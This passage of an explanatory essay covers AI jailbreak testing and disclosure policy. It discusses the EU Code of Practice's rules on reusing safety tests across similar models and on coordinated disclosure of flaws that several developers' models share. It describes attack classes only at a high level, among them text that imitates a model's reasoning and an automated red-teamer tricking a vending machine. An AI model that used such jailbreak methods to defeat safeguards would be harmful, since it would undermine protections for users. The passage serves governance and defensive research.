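Chang and colleagues could be the most open because their prompts came from public benchmarks and their models are small research models that nobody relies on. The same table of labels for a commercial model would give attackers a list of prompts to try. Leaving out the responses adds little security in their case, since anyone can download the models and generate new responses.

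### When one model's tests can stand for another's

Regulators also have to decide how similar two models must be before a developer can skip some tests. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. Jailbreaks can defeat the safeguards against those harms.

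The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has separate provisions for a model's own earlier tests and for tests of a similar model. A company must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but it doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It must also run lighter tests during the model's life, at points it can define by time, training computation or stage of development. Testing a sample of old attack prompts after each update would fit this requirement well.

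Companies must normally let qualified outside evaluators test the model too. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company can skip this if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

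The exemption is practical because qualified evaluators could hardly examine every version from every company as quickly as OpenAI updated two GPT-5.6 models, which took less than four weeks. The difficulty is in showing that two models are similar. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on Kris Yotam's wiki*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the decision depends partly on whether the models perform comparably on benchmarks.

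Two models with similar abilities and refusal rates on benchmarks may still be vulnerable to different attacks. Chang and colleagues' results suggest a stricter standard for reusing safeguard tests. Their models had almost identical profiles only when they shared both a pretraining run and safety data, so reusing most tests would be reasonable for such a pair. For any other pair, a company could compare the two models on a sample of attack prompts and send the new one to outside evaluators if the profiles differ. The code is not known to require this proposed check, and regulators would still have to decide how large a difference should trigger outside evaluation.

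### Disclosing a flaw that several developers share

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that this process needs to change for AI models because many of their flaws have no known fix. They recommend longer deadlines and coordination among more organisations, particularly for open-source models.

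They also propose recording an unfixable flaw as a class and each working attack on a particular system as a separate entry. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning is a good example. GPT-Red discovered it, another research group found it independently, and it was the most successful strategy in the Arena. A single notice could warn every developer about the general method, and the exact prompts could go only to the developers whose models they broke.

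Some researchers would prefer separate disclosure centres for AI because they think rules made for software could hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. This argument is convincing for agents, where the fix may well be an outside check on payments or file access. It is weaker for a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice, since there may be no other software to fix.

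The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, but this duty doesn't cover warning competitors about a flaw before anyone exploits it. The code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods, which could help them find flaws their models share.

A developer also has an incentive to publish as soon as its own newest model is safe. OpenAI published examples of GPT-Red's attacks six days after releasing GPT-5.6, which resisted them. Users of its older models, and of other companies' models, may not have had the same protection. OpenAI reported the flaws in the vending machine that GPT-Red had tricked, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results. That case was easier to handle because the affected system was known.

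Someone who finds a flaw in a model first has to learn who is affected. Running one attack 20 times on each of ten models takes only 200 responses, so this check could become a routine step before publication. It would still miss private fine-tuned versions of those models, which often inherit the original's weaknesses. The finder has no way to identify the owners of these versions.
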